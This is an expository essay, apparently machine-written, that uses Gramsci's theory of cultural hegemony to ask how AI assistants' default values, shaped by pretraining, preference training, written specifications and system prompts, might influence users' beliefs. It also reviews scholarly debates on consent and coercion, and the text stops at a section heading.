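# Gramsci's Cultural Hegemony as a Model of How AI Assistants' Default Values Shape Users' Beliefs

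## Gramsci's question and what an assistant's default values are

Antonio Gramsci (1891–1937) was an Italian journalist and communist leader who spent the last ten years of his life as a prisoner of Mussolini's government. In prison he argued that a dominant social group in a modern society keeps its position mainly by winning consent to its leadership, while holding force in reserve. He called this hegemony. Later writers often call it "cultural hegemony" because the group wins so much of that consent through schools, churches and newspapers.

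AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots and writing aids, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. More than a billion people now use them for facts, advice and drafts, and the answers contain judgments about what matters. In *Gramsci's Nightmare*, a lecture in Copenhagen that connected Gramsci's ideas to AI, Ethan Zuckerman (2025), a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts, argued that language models preserve the outlook of the people whose writing went into them, in a form that even the models' owners find hard to change. Whether Gramsci's account fits AI assistants depends first on what he was trying to explain and on what it means for software to have values "by default".

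### The defeat in Turin

Gramsci grew up poor in Sardinia and won a stipend in 1911 to study in Turin, the city of the FIAT car factories. He left the university for socialist journalism in 1915. In 1919 and 1920, workers in Turin occupied their factories and tried to run them through factory councils, which had started as grievance committees. Gramsci's review, *L'Ordine Nuovo*, promoted the councils as the beginnings of a workers' state, with the Russian soviets as an example. When the occupations were defeated, Gramsci blamed the Socialist Party for failing to lead the movement politically, and in January 1921 he joined the communists who broke away from the party.

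The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* recounts how fascist squads burned down union offices across northern Italy and attacked workers and peasants through 1921 and 1922. In October 1922 the king invited Mussolini to lead a government. Gramsci entered parliament in 1924 and became general secretary of the Communist Party that summer. The authorities arrested him on 8 November 1926, even though his seat should have protected him from prosecution. In 1928, after the prosecutor had said "We must stop this brain from functioning for twenty years," a special tribunal sentenced him to more than twenty years in prison.

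The old order in Russia collapsed in 1917. Italy came out of the First World War with mass strikes, occupied factories and a strong socialist vote, but its propertied classes kept their position under a harsher government. Gramsci asked why the old order had survived in Western Europe when it had fallen in Russia.

Gramsci had part of an answer before his arrest. In September 1926 he wrote that the ruling class in advanced capitalist countries had "political and organizational reserves" that its Russian counterpart had lacked. Economic crisis alone did not bring down the state, because various middle classes steered workers and peasants away from revolution. In prison he traced these reserves to civil society, by which he meant nominally private institutions such as schools, churches, newspapers and associations. He called Russian civil society "primordial and gelatinous", so a party that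 seized the state there met little further resistance. Gramsci, writing a decade after the First World War, compared the sturdy institutions around a Western state to trenches.

Gramsci's question concerns what holds a society together when fascist squads are not in the streets, and it allows that force also plays a part. Zuckerman comes close to claiming that culture explains everything when he calls it the most powerful tool the ruling classes have, but squads and police did a great deal to decide the outcome in Italy. Gramsci himself, in theses he wrote with his colleague Palmiro Togliatti for a party congress in January 1926, described fascism as preserving the rule of northern capitalists and southern landowners by armed force.

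Gramsci pursued this question in his prison notebooks. He dated the first one 8 February 1929 and kept writing until 1935, filling thirty-three notebooks with around three thousand pages. Prison officials read what he wrote, so he muted or omitted references to current politics, and he probably called Marxism "the philosophy of praxis" partly to get it past them. He revised many notes, which suggests a plan of sorts, but he did not write them for publication and left no guide to their order. After his death, his sister-in-law, Tatiana Schucht, retrieved the notebooks, which were hidden in a bank for a year before they reached Moscow. Most English-language readers know them through a selection that Quintin Hoare and Geoffrey Nowell Smith translated in 1971. Gramsci uses the word hegemony with shifting emphasis, sometimes on leadership and sometimes on domination as well, so any neat list of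 what hegemony requires is an interpreter's reconstruction.

### How an assistant comes to have default values

An assistant's default values are the judgments, framings and priorities it shows when nobody has asked it to take a side. A language model picks its words by probability, so its answers to the same question vary somewhat, and a default is a tendency across many of them. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, is different because it changes with the user's views. A default can enter, without anyone intending it, at any of four stages, and the developer has a different degree of control at each.

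During the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. In Zuckerman's example, the model learns that "the car drove down the" is likelier to end with "road" than "sofa", without a programmer telling it that cars drive on roads. The model learns social expectations the same way. Zuckerman reports that, given a sentence about a woman's job, a model is three to six times as likely to choose an occupation stereotypically linked to women, such as nurse, as one linked to men, such as carpenter.

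The choice of training text measurably affects a model's biases. Zuckerman describes an audit of C4, a large collection of web pages that many developers have used for training. The auditors asked models loaded questions with no right answer, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. A model trained on C4 favoured Jewish characters over Muslim ones. The gap was smaller in a model trained on the *New York Times*, and a model trained on Al Jazeera's text showed none. Sources also contribute very unequally to C4. Wikipedia is its second-largest source, the *New York Times* is its fourth, and Zuckerman's personal blog, with some 400,000 words and word fragments, ranks 42,458th. The filters developers use to remove offensive pages disproportionately remove African American Vernacular English and writing by queer people.

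A model fresh from this stage is not yet an assistant. It continues text, and it may well continue a question with three more questions. Developers first train it on sample conversations that show what a good reply looks like. Then they collect judgments. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater, who may be a person or another AI model, picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices the developer trains a second program, a reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the standard version, the scores *r* have to predict the raters' choices through this formula:

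probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. In the last step, the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behavior.

The formula can turn a mild majority preference among raters into a strong default. It gives each answer a single score that doesn't account for who the rater was. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a reassuring answer and 40% prefer a blunter one. The reassuring answer gets a slightly higher score, by about 0.4 points. An assistant trained hard towards high scores will then give the reassuring answer nearly every time, whereas one that matched the raters' preferences would give it 60% of the time.

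Companies also write down how they want their assistants to behave, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The goals they set out include honesty, even-handedness on contested political questions and respect for a user's right to make personal decisions. These documents take effect when the company gives them to raters as guidelines, has a model grade answers against them, or includes them in the training material. A person or a model has to interpret them in the process. Applying an instruction to be balanced on contested questions, for example, requires deciding which questions are contested, and that decision is itself one of the more consequential defaults an assistant can have.

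The last layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. In Zuckerman's example, a request for a red velvet cake recipe may reach the model with hundreds of instructions about tone, style and forbidden subjects. The system prompt does not change the numbers set in training, so a company can rewrite it in an afternoon, as Elon Musk's programmers have done with his assistant Grok. Businesses that build products on another company's model write their own system prompts.

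### What this looks like in an answer

Suppose a 30-year-old woman asks an assistant whether to take a better job in another city when her aging parents want her to stay. The assistant might begin with salary and career prospects, then discuss her own happiness. It might tell her that guilt is normal, suggest weekly video calls, and end by reminding her that only she can decide.

Every sentence in that answer could be true, but because the job comes first, the parents appear as a drawback of taking it. The answer doesn't mention that she may owe them care regardless of how she feels, that her brothers and parents should perhaps have a say, or that her religion might bear on the decision. It assumes that the decision is hers alone and that guilt is a feeling to manage rather than a possible sign that she is about to do something wrong. Another answer could be just as accurate but start by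 asking who will look after her parents in five years, and treat the move as the choice that needs justifying.

The example is invented, but each stage of production could plausibly affect an answer like this one. The training text contains many career-advice columns. Raters may prefer a warm reply that avoids judging anyone. A written specification may call for respect for the user's autonomy, and a system prompt requiring short answers may lead the assistant to cut the one paragraph that mentioned her brothers. There is also no obvious way to write an answer with no lean. Even a list of pros and cons requires choosing which ones to include. Asking her what matters most to her sounds neutral, but it leaves the decision to her alone.

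Friends and newspaper columnists also have leanings, but an assistant is unusual because it can show much the same leaning to everyone who brings it a similar problem, so it matters how many people do.

### How many people, and how few companies

Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT grew from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. In December 2026, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relaying Bloomberg, specified that these were weekly users and that over 100 million of them paid. Google's Gemini app gained 350 million monthly users in a year and passed a billion in October, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Some people also encounter assistants without opening one, through Google's search engine. Its AI Mode, which replies with generated text, had more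 than a billion monthly users in July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*.

These numbers can't be added together, because many people use more than one service and the companies count over different periods. Outside estimates are also lower than the companies' own. Digital Today (2026), citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported 662 million monthly users for Gemini around the end of May, while Google announced 950 million in July, a difference too large to be explained by two months of growth.

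The market looks more or less concentrated depending on the measure. At the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of users, Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%, about 84% in total, while every other assistant had less than 5%. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reasonably treated these figures as a sign of growing competition. But Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek took nearly 90% of the time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter. The market hardly looks competitive when measured by sessions. The research firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September, with no rival reaching 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). These measures can all be right if many people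 have tried a second assistant but still ask the first most of their questions. Sessions are probably the better guide to the influence of default answers, since a person who opens an app once a month sees few of its defaults.

What people ask about matters as much. The best evidence is a working paper by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard, which analysed about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Practical guidance made up around 29% of use. Within a year, seeking information had risen from 14% to 24% and writing had fallen from 36% to 24%, so the three together came to about 77%, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. At July 2025's volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, guidance alone would have meant roughly 700 million messages daily. A good part of that, such as help with fractions, has little to do with values. Tutoring was about a tenth of all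 messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The study also covered only consumer accounts, and ChatGPT has gained some 500 million weekly users since. The shift towards seeking information seems to have continued. OpenAI now puts ChatGPT's search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's volume but has not explained how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

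These figures measure reach, which a telephone network also has without giving its subscribers a view of the good life. Assistants, however, supply content, and that content favors some values over others, so they are at least likely to influence what people believe and take for granted. This influence may be hegemony in Gramsci's sense, in which some group leads and the people it leads come to accept its direction. It may be a weaker effect, made up of many small nudges that never add up to a shared outlook. Or it may be something else, which his vocabulary describes badly.

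## Hegemony as leadership by consent with force in reserve

Gramsci's most compact account of hegemony comes in a note about intellectuals, on page 12 of *Selections from the Prison Notebooks* (1971). He argued that priests, teachers, lawyers and officials act as the "deputies" of society's dominant group. They organise the "spontaneous" consent that most people give to the general direction the group imposes on social life. They also staff the state's machinery of coercion, which enforces discipline on groups that withhold consent. Gramsci added that this machinery covers the whole of society, including people who currently consent, because it exists for when consent fails.

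Gramsci himself put "spontaneous" in quotation marks. Nobody orders people to consent, but many people earn their living by encouraging it. People consent to a direction for society as a whole, such as an economy that runs on private ownership, which is broader than a law or a government. A man can therefore hate the prime minister and the salt tax and still consent in Gramsci's sense.

Gramsci thought people consent to a dominant group's leadership because its position in production gives it prestige, and that prestige gives them confidence in it. He did not explain how this happens, but presumably people who see a class running the farms and factories they depend on come to think it competent to run other things too. England is an awkward case for this claim. Gramsci wrote a few pages later that the landed aristocracy there lost its economic supremacy to the industrialists but kept its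 political and intellectual supremacy for a long time. He explained that the industrialists took the aristocrats on as their governing and intellectual layer. Even if that is right, prestige can evidently outlast the economic role that produced it, and a newer group can benefit from it.

### Leading allies and dominating opponents

In *The Antinomies of Antonio Gramsci*, Perry Anderson (2017) traced the term "hegemony" to Russian Marxists of the 1890s, who used *gegemoniya* for the leadership that a small working class should exercise over peasants and others in overthrowing the Tsar. Lenin wrote that a class without the ambition to lead in this way was still only a guild or a collection of guilds. The Communist International, the Moscow-based organisation of communist parties, spread the term abroad. At its 1922 congress, which Gramsci attended, it also applied the term to employers, whose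 position was safe as long as workers kept their economic grievances separate from politics. Gramsci developed this passing remark in a resolution into a theory of how capitalist societies hold together.

One of Gramsci's first long notes on hegemony concerns the unification of Italy in the nineteenth century. He wrote that a social group leads its allies and dominates its opponents, and that it has to lead before it can win government. His example was the Moderates, the liberal monarchists who led the more democratic Action Party during unification. After winning power, they continued to absorb active members of other parties into the governing class, including some who had seemed irreconcilable enemies. This deprived the opposition of its leaders, often for a long time, and extended the Moderates' leadership to adversaries as well as allies.

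### Civil society and the integral state

On page 12 Gramsci divides the institutions above the economy into two levels. The dominant group exercises hegemony in civil society and commands through law and government in political society, or the state in the usual sense. He did not keep to this division elsewhere. He counted the schools and the courts among the state's most important means of raising the population to a cultural and moral level that suits the economy, and added that many private initiatives work towards the same end. He also described hegemony in a parliamentary system as a varying mixture of force and consent in which force never prevails too far.

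These notes led Gramsci to a wider concept of the state, which he called the state in its integral meaning. It consists of political society plus civil society, or "hegemony armoured with coercion". A church school or newspaper belongs to the integral state even if no minister controls it, because it helps the dominant group govern.

Gramsci used free trade as one of his examples. He argued that laissez-faire is itself a form of regulation, which governments introduce and maintain through legislation and coercion. A market needs courts to enforce contracts and police to protect property. Liberals held that economic life belonged to civil society and that the state should leave it alone. Gramsci thought the line between state and civil society was useful for analysis, but that liberals mistook it for a real division in the world.

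### Concessions and the universal plane

In a note that Anderson quotes, Gramsci says hegemony presupposes that the leading group takes account of the interests and tendencies of the groups it leads, forms "a certain balance of compromise" with them, and makes sacrifices of an "economico-corporative" kind, meaning sacrifices of the immediate material interests of a trade or class, such as wages, rents or tariffs. He also implies a limit to these sacrifices, since he insists in the same note that hegemony rests on the leading group's decisive role in the economy. Employers who accept a shorter working day, for instance, give up some profit but still own the factories.

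Concessions alone would produce only a bargain. Gramsci thought a group becomes hegemonic when it also presents its aims as those of society as a whole. Rival ideologies compete until one of them, or a combination, prevails and spreads through society. This moves disputes onto a "universal" plane, where people argue about liberty or the good of the nation instead of the demands of one class. The outlook itself, and not just its slogans, has to change to make room for what other groups want.

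Gramsci's model for this kind of leadership was the Jacobins, the radical party of the French Revolution. As Pierce explains in *Hegemony After Hegemony, pt. 1*, their club consisted mostly of educated professionals and property owners, whose interests differed from those of the Paris workers. The Jacobins compromised on some of their own interests and took up some of the workers' demands, which let them present the struggle of one fairly comfortable group as the struggle of the whole nation. In Gramsci's account, the workers got something in return for their support, which distinguishes this kind of leadership from a swindle.

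Gramsci called the result of a lasting alliance a historical bloc, a set of social forces held together by economic arrangements and a shared outlook. He thought neither would be enough alone. Without material forces behind them, he wrote, ideologies would be "individual fancies". An alliance also cannot rest on threats between its members. Force works against enemies, he argued, but is no use against people whose goodwill and enthusiasm you need, so compromise is the only practical way to bring them in.

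### War of manoeuvre and war of position

Gramsci compared civil society to the trenches of the First World War. An artillery barrage would seem to have destroyed the enemy's whole defensive system, but the advancing infantry would find that it had damaged only the outer surface. He thought economic crises worked the same way in politics. A slump can wreck businesses and bring down a cabinet while leaving the ruling group with its confidence, newspapers and parties, and it does not by itself organise the group's opponents. Gramsci wrote this between 1930 and 1932, and Anderson suspects that his real target was the Communist International, which in 1928 had adopted an insurrectionary line that Gramsci opposed.

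A war of manoeuvre is a rapid attack on the state, as in Russia in 1917. A war of position is a slow contest for support and organisation throughout civil society. Where civil society is strong, the war of position has to come first, and opponents of the existing order fight it to build a rival leadership, or counter-hegemony. Gramsci said that neither side can choose which kind of war to fight, because the balance of forces imposes one or the other. He did not think the war of position made force unnecessary. In advanced states he gave the rapid attack a smaller, tactical role, much as generals had done with siege warfare. Athos Lisa, a fellow prisoner, reported that Gramsci still expected the workers' party to need a military organisation at the decisive moment.

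### Croce and the southern peasants

Gramsci was working on an essay about the Italian South, *Some Aspects of the Southern Question*, when police arrested him in 1926. The essay contains his best example of how consent spreads through a society. He argued that the political weakness of southern peasants was partly due to Benedetto Croce, a liberal philosopher in Naples whose work very few of them can have read.

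Humphrys (2024) recounts in *Hegemony as a Protean Concept* that the essay opens by quoting an earlier claim from Gramsci's journal that northern capitalists had reduced the South to an exploitable colony. The big southern landowners had compromised with those capitalists and shared in running the unified state. The peasants had good reason to object and did at times revolt, but they seldom organised for long or across districts.

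In the notebooks, Gramsci describes how village professionals mediated between peasants and the authorities. A peasant who needed a contract, a permit or a lawsuit went to the notary or the lawyer, who put him in touch with the local and national administration. Gramsci observed that such professional help is hard to separate from political influence. The peasant respected the professionals' position but sometimes showed contempt for it, out of envy and real anger. He also hoped that one of his sons would join them, preferably as a priest, because a priest gave the family useful connections with the gentry. Some of the people best able to lead the peasants therefore had good reason to move into another class.

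There were also radical southern intellectuals who might have organised the peasantry, but in Gramsci's account Croce drew them into national and European culture, and through it under the influence of the ruling class. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Croce attributed Italy's failings more to the lack of a unifying culture, a kind of secular civic faith, than to economic underdevelopment. A young man from a poor southern town who accepted this had a reason to concern himself with culture rather than with who owned the land around the town. Gramsci, a southerner himself, had felt the same attraction, and later admitted that he had been "tendentially somewhat Crocean" in his youth.

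Croce influenced educated people, some of whom might otherwise have led a revolt, while village professionals handled the peasants' daily dealings with the state. The peasants had no one to work out an alternative with, so Croce did not have to convince them that the landowners deserved their estates. Probably without intending to, he absorbed rival intellectuals much as the Moderates had absorbed rival politicians.

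Croce leaves force out of his picture of this order. His history of Europe begins in 1815 and his history of Italy in 1871, after the wars and upheavals that had made the societies he describes. Gramsci asked whether this omission was accidental or biased. Leaving out how liberal Italy came about helped Croce present it as a moral and cultural achievement.

This is a plausible explanation of why rural revolts stayed local, but the evidence is mostly Gramsci's observation of a society he knew well. He had no way to find out how many peasants consented. A tenant who will lose his plot if he defies the landlord may keep quiet for that reason alone, without any influence from priests or philosophers. Anderson makes the general point that economic pressure of this kind doesn't fit neatly under either coercion or consent. This is a real gap in Gramsci's scheme, and it affects his account of the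 southern peasants.

### Where does the coercion sit?

Anderson wrote his essay in late 1976, when the Italian Communist Party was keeping a Christian Democratic government in power and presenting Gramsci as a forerunner of its gradual, parliamentary road to socialism. According to *Gramsci and the political*, Communists across Western Europe who favored this road, the "Eurocommunists", read him as saying that political power really lay in civil society. Anderson did not believe that Gramsci had meant this, but he argued that the notebooks left room for it because they contain three incompatible accounts of where consent and coercion lie.

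| Gramsci's account | Where consent lies | Where coercion lies | Anderson's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society outweighs the state | Civil society | The state | Parliament itself produces consent |
| Civil society and the state balance each other | Both | Both | Only the state may legally use force |
| The state includes civil society, or is identical with it | The enlarged state | The enlarged state | Parliamentary democracy becomes hard to tell from fascism |

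The objection about parliament is the most serious. Anderson thought the strongest source of consent in a Western democracy was the vote, because people who elect their government believe that they rule themselves, and many of them do not think there is a ruling class at all. If consent came mainly from newspapers, churches and schools instead, socialists could hope to win them over one by one and then legislate. Anderson also considered force outside the state. The fascist squads of 1920 to 1922 were private and violent, but he argued that they could wreck union offices only because the police and army let them.

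In Anderson's own solution, consent comes from both the state and civil society, but coercion comes only from the state. He compared consent to paper money and coercion to the gold that backed it under the old monetary system. People paid each other in notes and rarely saw the gold, but the notes were sound because the gold was in the bank, and in a panic everyone wanted it. Similarly, a parliamentary democracy relies on consent from day to day, while the army stays in its barracks until a revolutionary crisis. But Anderson admitted that gold is valuable partly because people agree to accept it, and that an army is useful to a government only while the soldiers agree to obey.

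Peter Thomas gave the longest reply in *The Gramscian Moment* (2009). He held that leadership and domination are "strategically differentiated forms of a unitary political power", as quoted in Workers' Liberty's *Review of "The Gramscian Moment" by Peter Thomas*. A class can win allies partly because it can hold down the alliance's enemies. Peasants, for example, have little reason to join a movement that promises them land if it can't stop the landlords from taking it back. Pass's *A (Liberal) Sheep in (Marxist) Wolf's Clothing* (2019) similarly argued that Anderson had turned analytical distinctions into separate places. For Pass, coercion supports hegemony everywhere. It disciplines opponents, applies to allies when their consent fades, and upholds the property and contracts on which civil society depends.

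Gramsci's remarks on free trade support this reading, because he says there that the separation of state and civil society is only methodological. But Pass is wrong to say that Anderson failed to acknowledge the integral state, since Anderson quotes the relevant formulas and objects to them. He thought Gramsci had stretched the idea of the state under the influence of Croce, who sometimes located the "true" state in private forces. Guzzone (2025), in *«Ethical or Cultural State»*, agrees that Gramsci inherited a concept of the state from Croce but argues that Gramsci gave it a different meaning, in which the state's educational work and private initiatives are distinct but form a unity.

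In a 2016 preface, Anderson replied to Thomas that commentators too readily assume a great thinker must be consistent. Gramsci himself had warned that his notes, written without the books they refer to, might need radical correction and could even prove to be the opposite of the truth. The Workers' Liberty reviewer admires Thomas's book but agrees with Anderson that talk of a "dialectical unity" hides the boundaries between the state and civil society, which in a parliamentary democracy allow workers to build their own organisations.

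Thomas and Pass are probably right about what Gramsci was trying to say, and Anderson is right that Gramsci left something important unexplained. Accepting that consent and coercion are aspects of one power doesn't tell us which institutions supply which, or how much of each a given society needs. We have to study the society to learn that. None of the three thinks that a ruling group in Gramsci's account can do without force, which is the most important point for defining hegemony.

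### Six conditions

Gramsci never listed the conditions for hegemony. The six here are reconstructed from his notes, and another reader could divide the material differently. According to Humphrys, Thomas sorts Gramsci's uses of the word into four connected meanings, ranging from social and political leadership in general to the hegemony of the workers' movement.

1. A leading group. On page 12 Gramsci attributes consent to the prestige of a "dominant fundamental group", and the note on concessions roots its leadership in the economy. The spread of a slang word fails this condition, because nobody leads it.
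2. An outlook generalised beyond that group. This comes from the passage on the "universal" plane. A lobby that asks for a tariff and nothing more does not have one.
3. Organisers who spread the outlook. These are the "deputies" of page 12, and in another note Gramsci says there is no organisation without intellectuals, by which he means organisers and leaders.
4. Consent to the direction that the group gives to social life, again from page 12. People may give it actively or passively, but obedience out of fear alone does not count.
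5. Concessions to the led, from the note on the balance of compromise. A group that won agreement by argument and gave nothing in return would fail here, however popular it was.
6. Force in reserve. On page 12 the coercive apparatus exists in anticipation of a crisis, and the formula for the integral state puts armour around hegemony.

These conditions are not equally well supported. Concessions could count as a cause of consent rather than a separate condition. Gramsci was also inconsistent about force. In a letter about Croce, he used "hegemony" for the moment of consent, as distinct from the moment of force, but in some of his notes he made force part of hegemony itself. Defining hegemony as leadership through consent, with coercion held in reserve, is compatible with both uses. The list omits the historical bloc because it is a result of lasting leadership, and the war of position because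 it is how others contest that leadership.

Many readers work with a shorter list. Humphrys cites Edward Said, who in *Orientalism* (1978) called hegemony indispensable for understanding cultural life, and Pablo Iglesias, a founder of the Spanish party Podemos, who took it to mean a set of primarily cultural mechanisms. A reader who goes further and equates hegemony with cultural influence would keep the outlook, the organisers and a loose notion of consent, but would drop the concessions, the force in reserve and the leading group, or at least the group's economic basis. Croce would then count as hegemonic because educated Italians read him, and the explanation would leave out the landowners, the northern industrialists and the police.

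## Consent, and how it differs from persuasion, manipulation and habit

In Gramsci's sense, a tenant consents if he admires his landlord and votes for him, but not if he obeys only for fear of eviction. Most people who live under an order they did not choose are somewhere in between, and Gramsci's account covers many societies or very few depending on how many of these intermediate cases count as consent.

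### Active and passive consent

In his note on intellectuals, Gramsci says that people can consent "actively or passively", but he doesn't explain the difference. He comes closest in a note on organisations, included in *A Gramsci Reader*, where he complains that members of parties and trade unions often regard the organisation as a being separate from themselves. Each member waits for it to act, and because many others are waiting too, nothing happens. He thinks the Catholic Church needs members like this, since intervention from below would break it up. Other organisations need "active and direct consent", with members taking part even if the result looks like tumult. He compares this to an orchestra in rehearsal, which makes a dreadful noise but has no other way of learning to play as one instrument.

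In a society, active consent means endorsing the direction a leading group gives to social life, and passive consent means merely going along with it. In *Hegemony and crisis*, Sau (2024) describes passive consent as following rules without embracing them. People may do this because the rules seem unavoidable, because of peer pressure or for fear of punishment. People who consent actively think the rules are good and follow them with more zeal. Sau calls the attitude of those who obey but resent it "conceptual dissent".

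This definition is too wide because it includes fear. A prisoner who stays in his cell because the guards have guns would then be consenting to prison, and consent would no longer differ from force. A better test is what people would do if refusing carried little penalty. If a tenant would stop paying rent once evictions ended, he was paying out of fear, but if he would keep paying because that is what tenants do, he was consenting passively. Researchers can rarely run this test, and many people would probably give a mixed result, but something close to it happens when an army collapses or the landlords flee.

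### Professing one outlook and acting on another

Gramsci noticed that people often profess one view of the world and act on another, and he suggested that their real view was the one they acted on. He thought self-deception might explain the mismatch in a few individuals, or even in a fair-sized group, but not in great masses of people. Instead, he thought a subordinate group has an undeveloped outlook of its own, which appears "occasionally and in flashes" when its members act together. In "normal times" they borrow another group's outlook and sincerely believe that they are following it.

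Gramsci described the same split inside a single worker, who has a "contradictory consciousness". One part is implicit in the worker's activity and unites him with his fellow workers. The other is what he says he believes, which he has inherited from the past and absorbed without criticism. A warehouse worker, for example, might say that everyone should look out for themselves and that pay is between each worker and the boss. But when the managers raise the hourly target, she slows down with everybody else so that nobody looks bad, and she covers for a colleague who is ill.

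Gramsci thought the outlook people profess influences how they behave and what they aim for, and that the contradiction between it and their other outlook could become strong enough to prevent any decision. Passive consent may therefore come from two outlooks that block each other rather than from mild agreement. The woman in the warehouse has enough solidarity to join a slowdown, but she can't explain, even to herself, why she and her colleagues should ask for more money together.

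One weakness of this account is that it lets the theorist decide which outlook really belongs to the worker. Gramsci favors the one her actions imply, but she might be slowing down because she is tired. People's conduct can also be worse than their principles. An employer who believes in equal pay but underpays women also acts on an outlook, and few people would call it sounder than the one he professes.

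### Persuasion, manipulation, nudges and the third dimension of power

Consent is an attitude, while persuasion, manipulation and nudging are ways of influencing people, any of which could produce it. Gramsci never required consent to arise without help. He wrote that the state requests consent but also "educates" it, through political associations and trade unions that the state leaves to the private initiative of the ruling class.

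A factory owner who wants his staff to accept night shifts could persuade them openly, by showing them the order book and answering their objections. They would know what he was doing and could reject his reasons. Gramsci doubted that argument achieves much by itself. He imagined a man of the people who loses a debate to someone better educated but keeps his view, because if he changed his mind whenever he lost, he might have to change it every day. The man trusts that somebody in his own group could have answered, and he remembers once hearing reasons that convinced him, though he can no longer repeat them. Gramsci thought good reasoning mainly sways people who are already wavering. If he is right, consent usually depends more on whom people trust than on which arguments they have heard.

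The owner could also spread a false rumour that the plant will close unless the staff agree. This is manipulation, because it bypasses their judgment, and they would probably withdraw their agreement if they found out he had lied. Pierce distinguishes hegemony from what Noam Chomsky calls manufactured consent, in which misinformation and corporate media subdue opposition. A hegemonic group may well lie, but it also has to offer something real, as the Jacobins did.

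A manager could put all staff on the night rota and let them opt out by filling in a form. This is a nudge, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) defines as a feature of how a choice is set up that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or greatly changing the incentives. Many staff would stay on the rota. Some would approve of night work and others would never have read the notice, so an unreturned form is very weak evidence of consent.

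Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974) describes a less visible kind of influence as the third of three dimensions of power. The first is winning open disputes, the second is keeping an issue off the agenda, and the third is shaping what people want so that they never form a grievance. An owner would have this third kind of power in a town where working nights had come to seem natural. Lukes discussed Matthew Crenson's study of two steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, which depended on U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. U.S. Steel hardly had to argue, because its reputation for power was enough to discourage people from raising the issue.

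Lukes's third dimension of power, the shaping of people's wants, overlaps with passive consent, but hegemony also includes concessions, which satisfy wants people already have. For both ideas, it is difficult to show that people would have wanted something else if nobody had influenced them. Lukes suggested looking at abnormal times, when the usual controls relax, an idea he took partly from Gramsci's remark about how groups behave in normal times.

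### Scott's hidden transcripts

The political scientist James C. Scott argued that the consent scholars find among the poor is often a performance. In front of a landlord or a master, people follow what he called the public transcript, the show of deference expected of them. Out of earshot they share a hidden transcript, which Diggit Magazine's *Hidden transcripts* describes as dissent that people carefully conceal for their own safety. Scott liked a scene from George Eliot's *Adam Bede* in which Mrs Poyser, a tenant farmer's wife, finally tells the old squire what she thinks of him after years of rehearsing speeches in her head. According to *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), Scott regarded the hidden transcript as a clear-eyed view of domination, and thought that what looked like hegemony was often only the public transcript taken at face value.

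Scott found more evidence in what people did. Subordinate groups drag their feet and pretend to comply, and he argued that scholars overlook this because nobody declares it as politics and it doesn't look like group action. Farmers in the Malaysian rice-growing village where he did fieldwork did not protest about the Islamic tithe, but officials collected only a small fraction of what they legally owed. Their case counts against treating the absence of protest as a sign that people are satisfied, which an essay in the radical newsletter Dissident Voice says liberal pluralists do.

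Scott criticized the idea of false consciousness, the Marxist term for beliefs that hide people's own situation and interests from them. The article *False consciousness* explains that, in Marx's theory, the lower classes are always a majority and would quickly overthrow the system if social institutions did not distort their thinking. Scott distinguished a "thick" version of this idea, in which people come to believe in the values that justify their low position, from a "thin" version, in which they only come to see that position as natural and inevitable and resign themselves to it. The two versions correspond roughly to active and passive consent.

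Scott rejected both versions. He argued against the thin version by pointing out that people who have never seen another social order can still imagine turning their own upside down, as peasants and slaves did in carnivals, songs and prophecies. But he accepted that something like the thick version might occur when many of the people at the bottom can expect to hold power some day, or when they are cut off from each other and closely watched.

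A Gramscian can agree with much of Scott's argument, since Gramsci expected words and deeds to diverge and warned, in his note on organisations, that silence can conceal many different views. But Gramsci differs from Scott in thinking that peasants believe what they say, rather than knowingly putting on an act.

A tenant can also despise his landlord and still consent to there being landlords. If he mutters that a decent squire would lower the rents, he is complaining about this squire and has perhaps accepted that there should be squires. Scott could answer that reminding a squire of his duties is the safest way to ask him for anything. *Negative Illusions*, by the psychologist John Jost, defends the idea of false consciousness differently, arguing that there is considerable psychological evidence for it, including people's failure to perceive injustice and their fatalism about it. This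 evidence supports the thin version at least as much as the thick one.

Scott's case is strongest for the settings he mainly studied, such as slavery, serfdom and poor villages, where people could lose their livelihood or their life for criticizing openly. It is weaker for parliamentary democracies, where people can join an opposition party and vote in secret, yet majorities have mostly left the economic order alone. Workplaces in those democracies are more like Scott's villages. Sau recounts Alessandro Delfanti's study of an Italian Amazon warehouse, where managers hold five-minute briefings at which workers have to share a "success story". Some of the workers ironically call these briefings "Alcoholics Anonymous meetings", so a visitor who saw only the briefing would badly overestimate their enthusiasm.

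### The dominant ideology thesis

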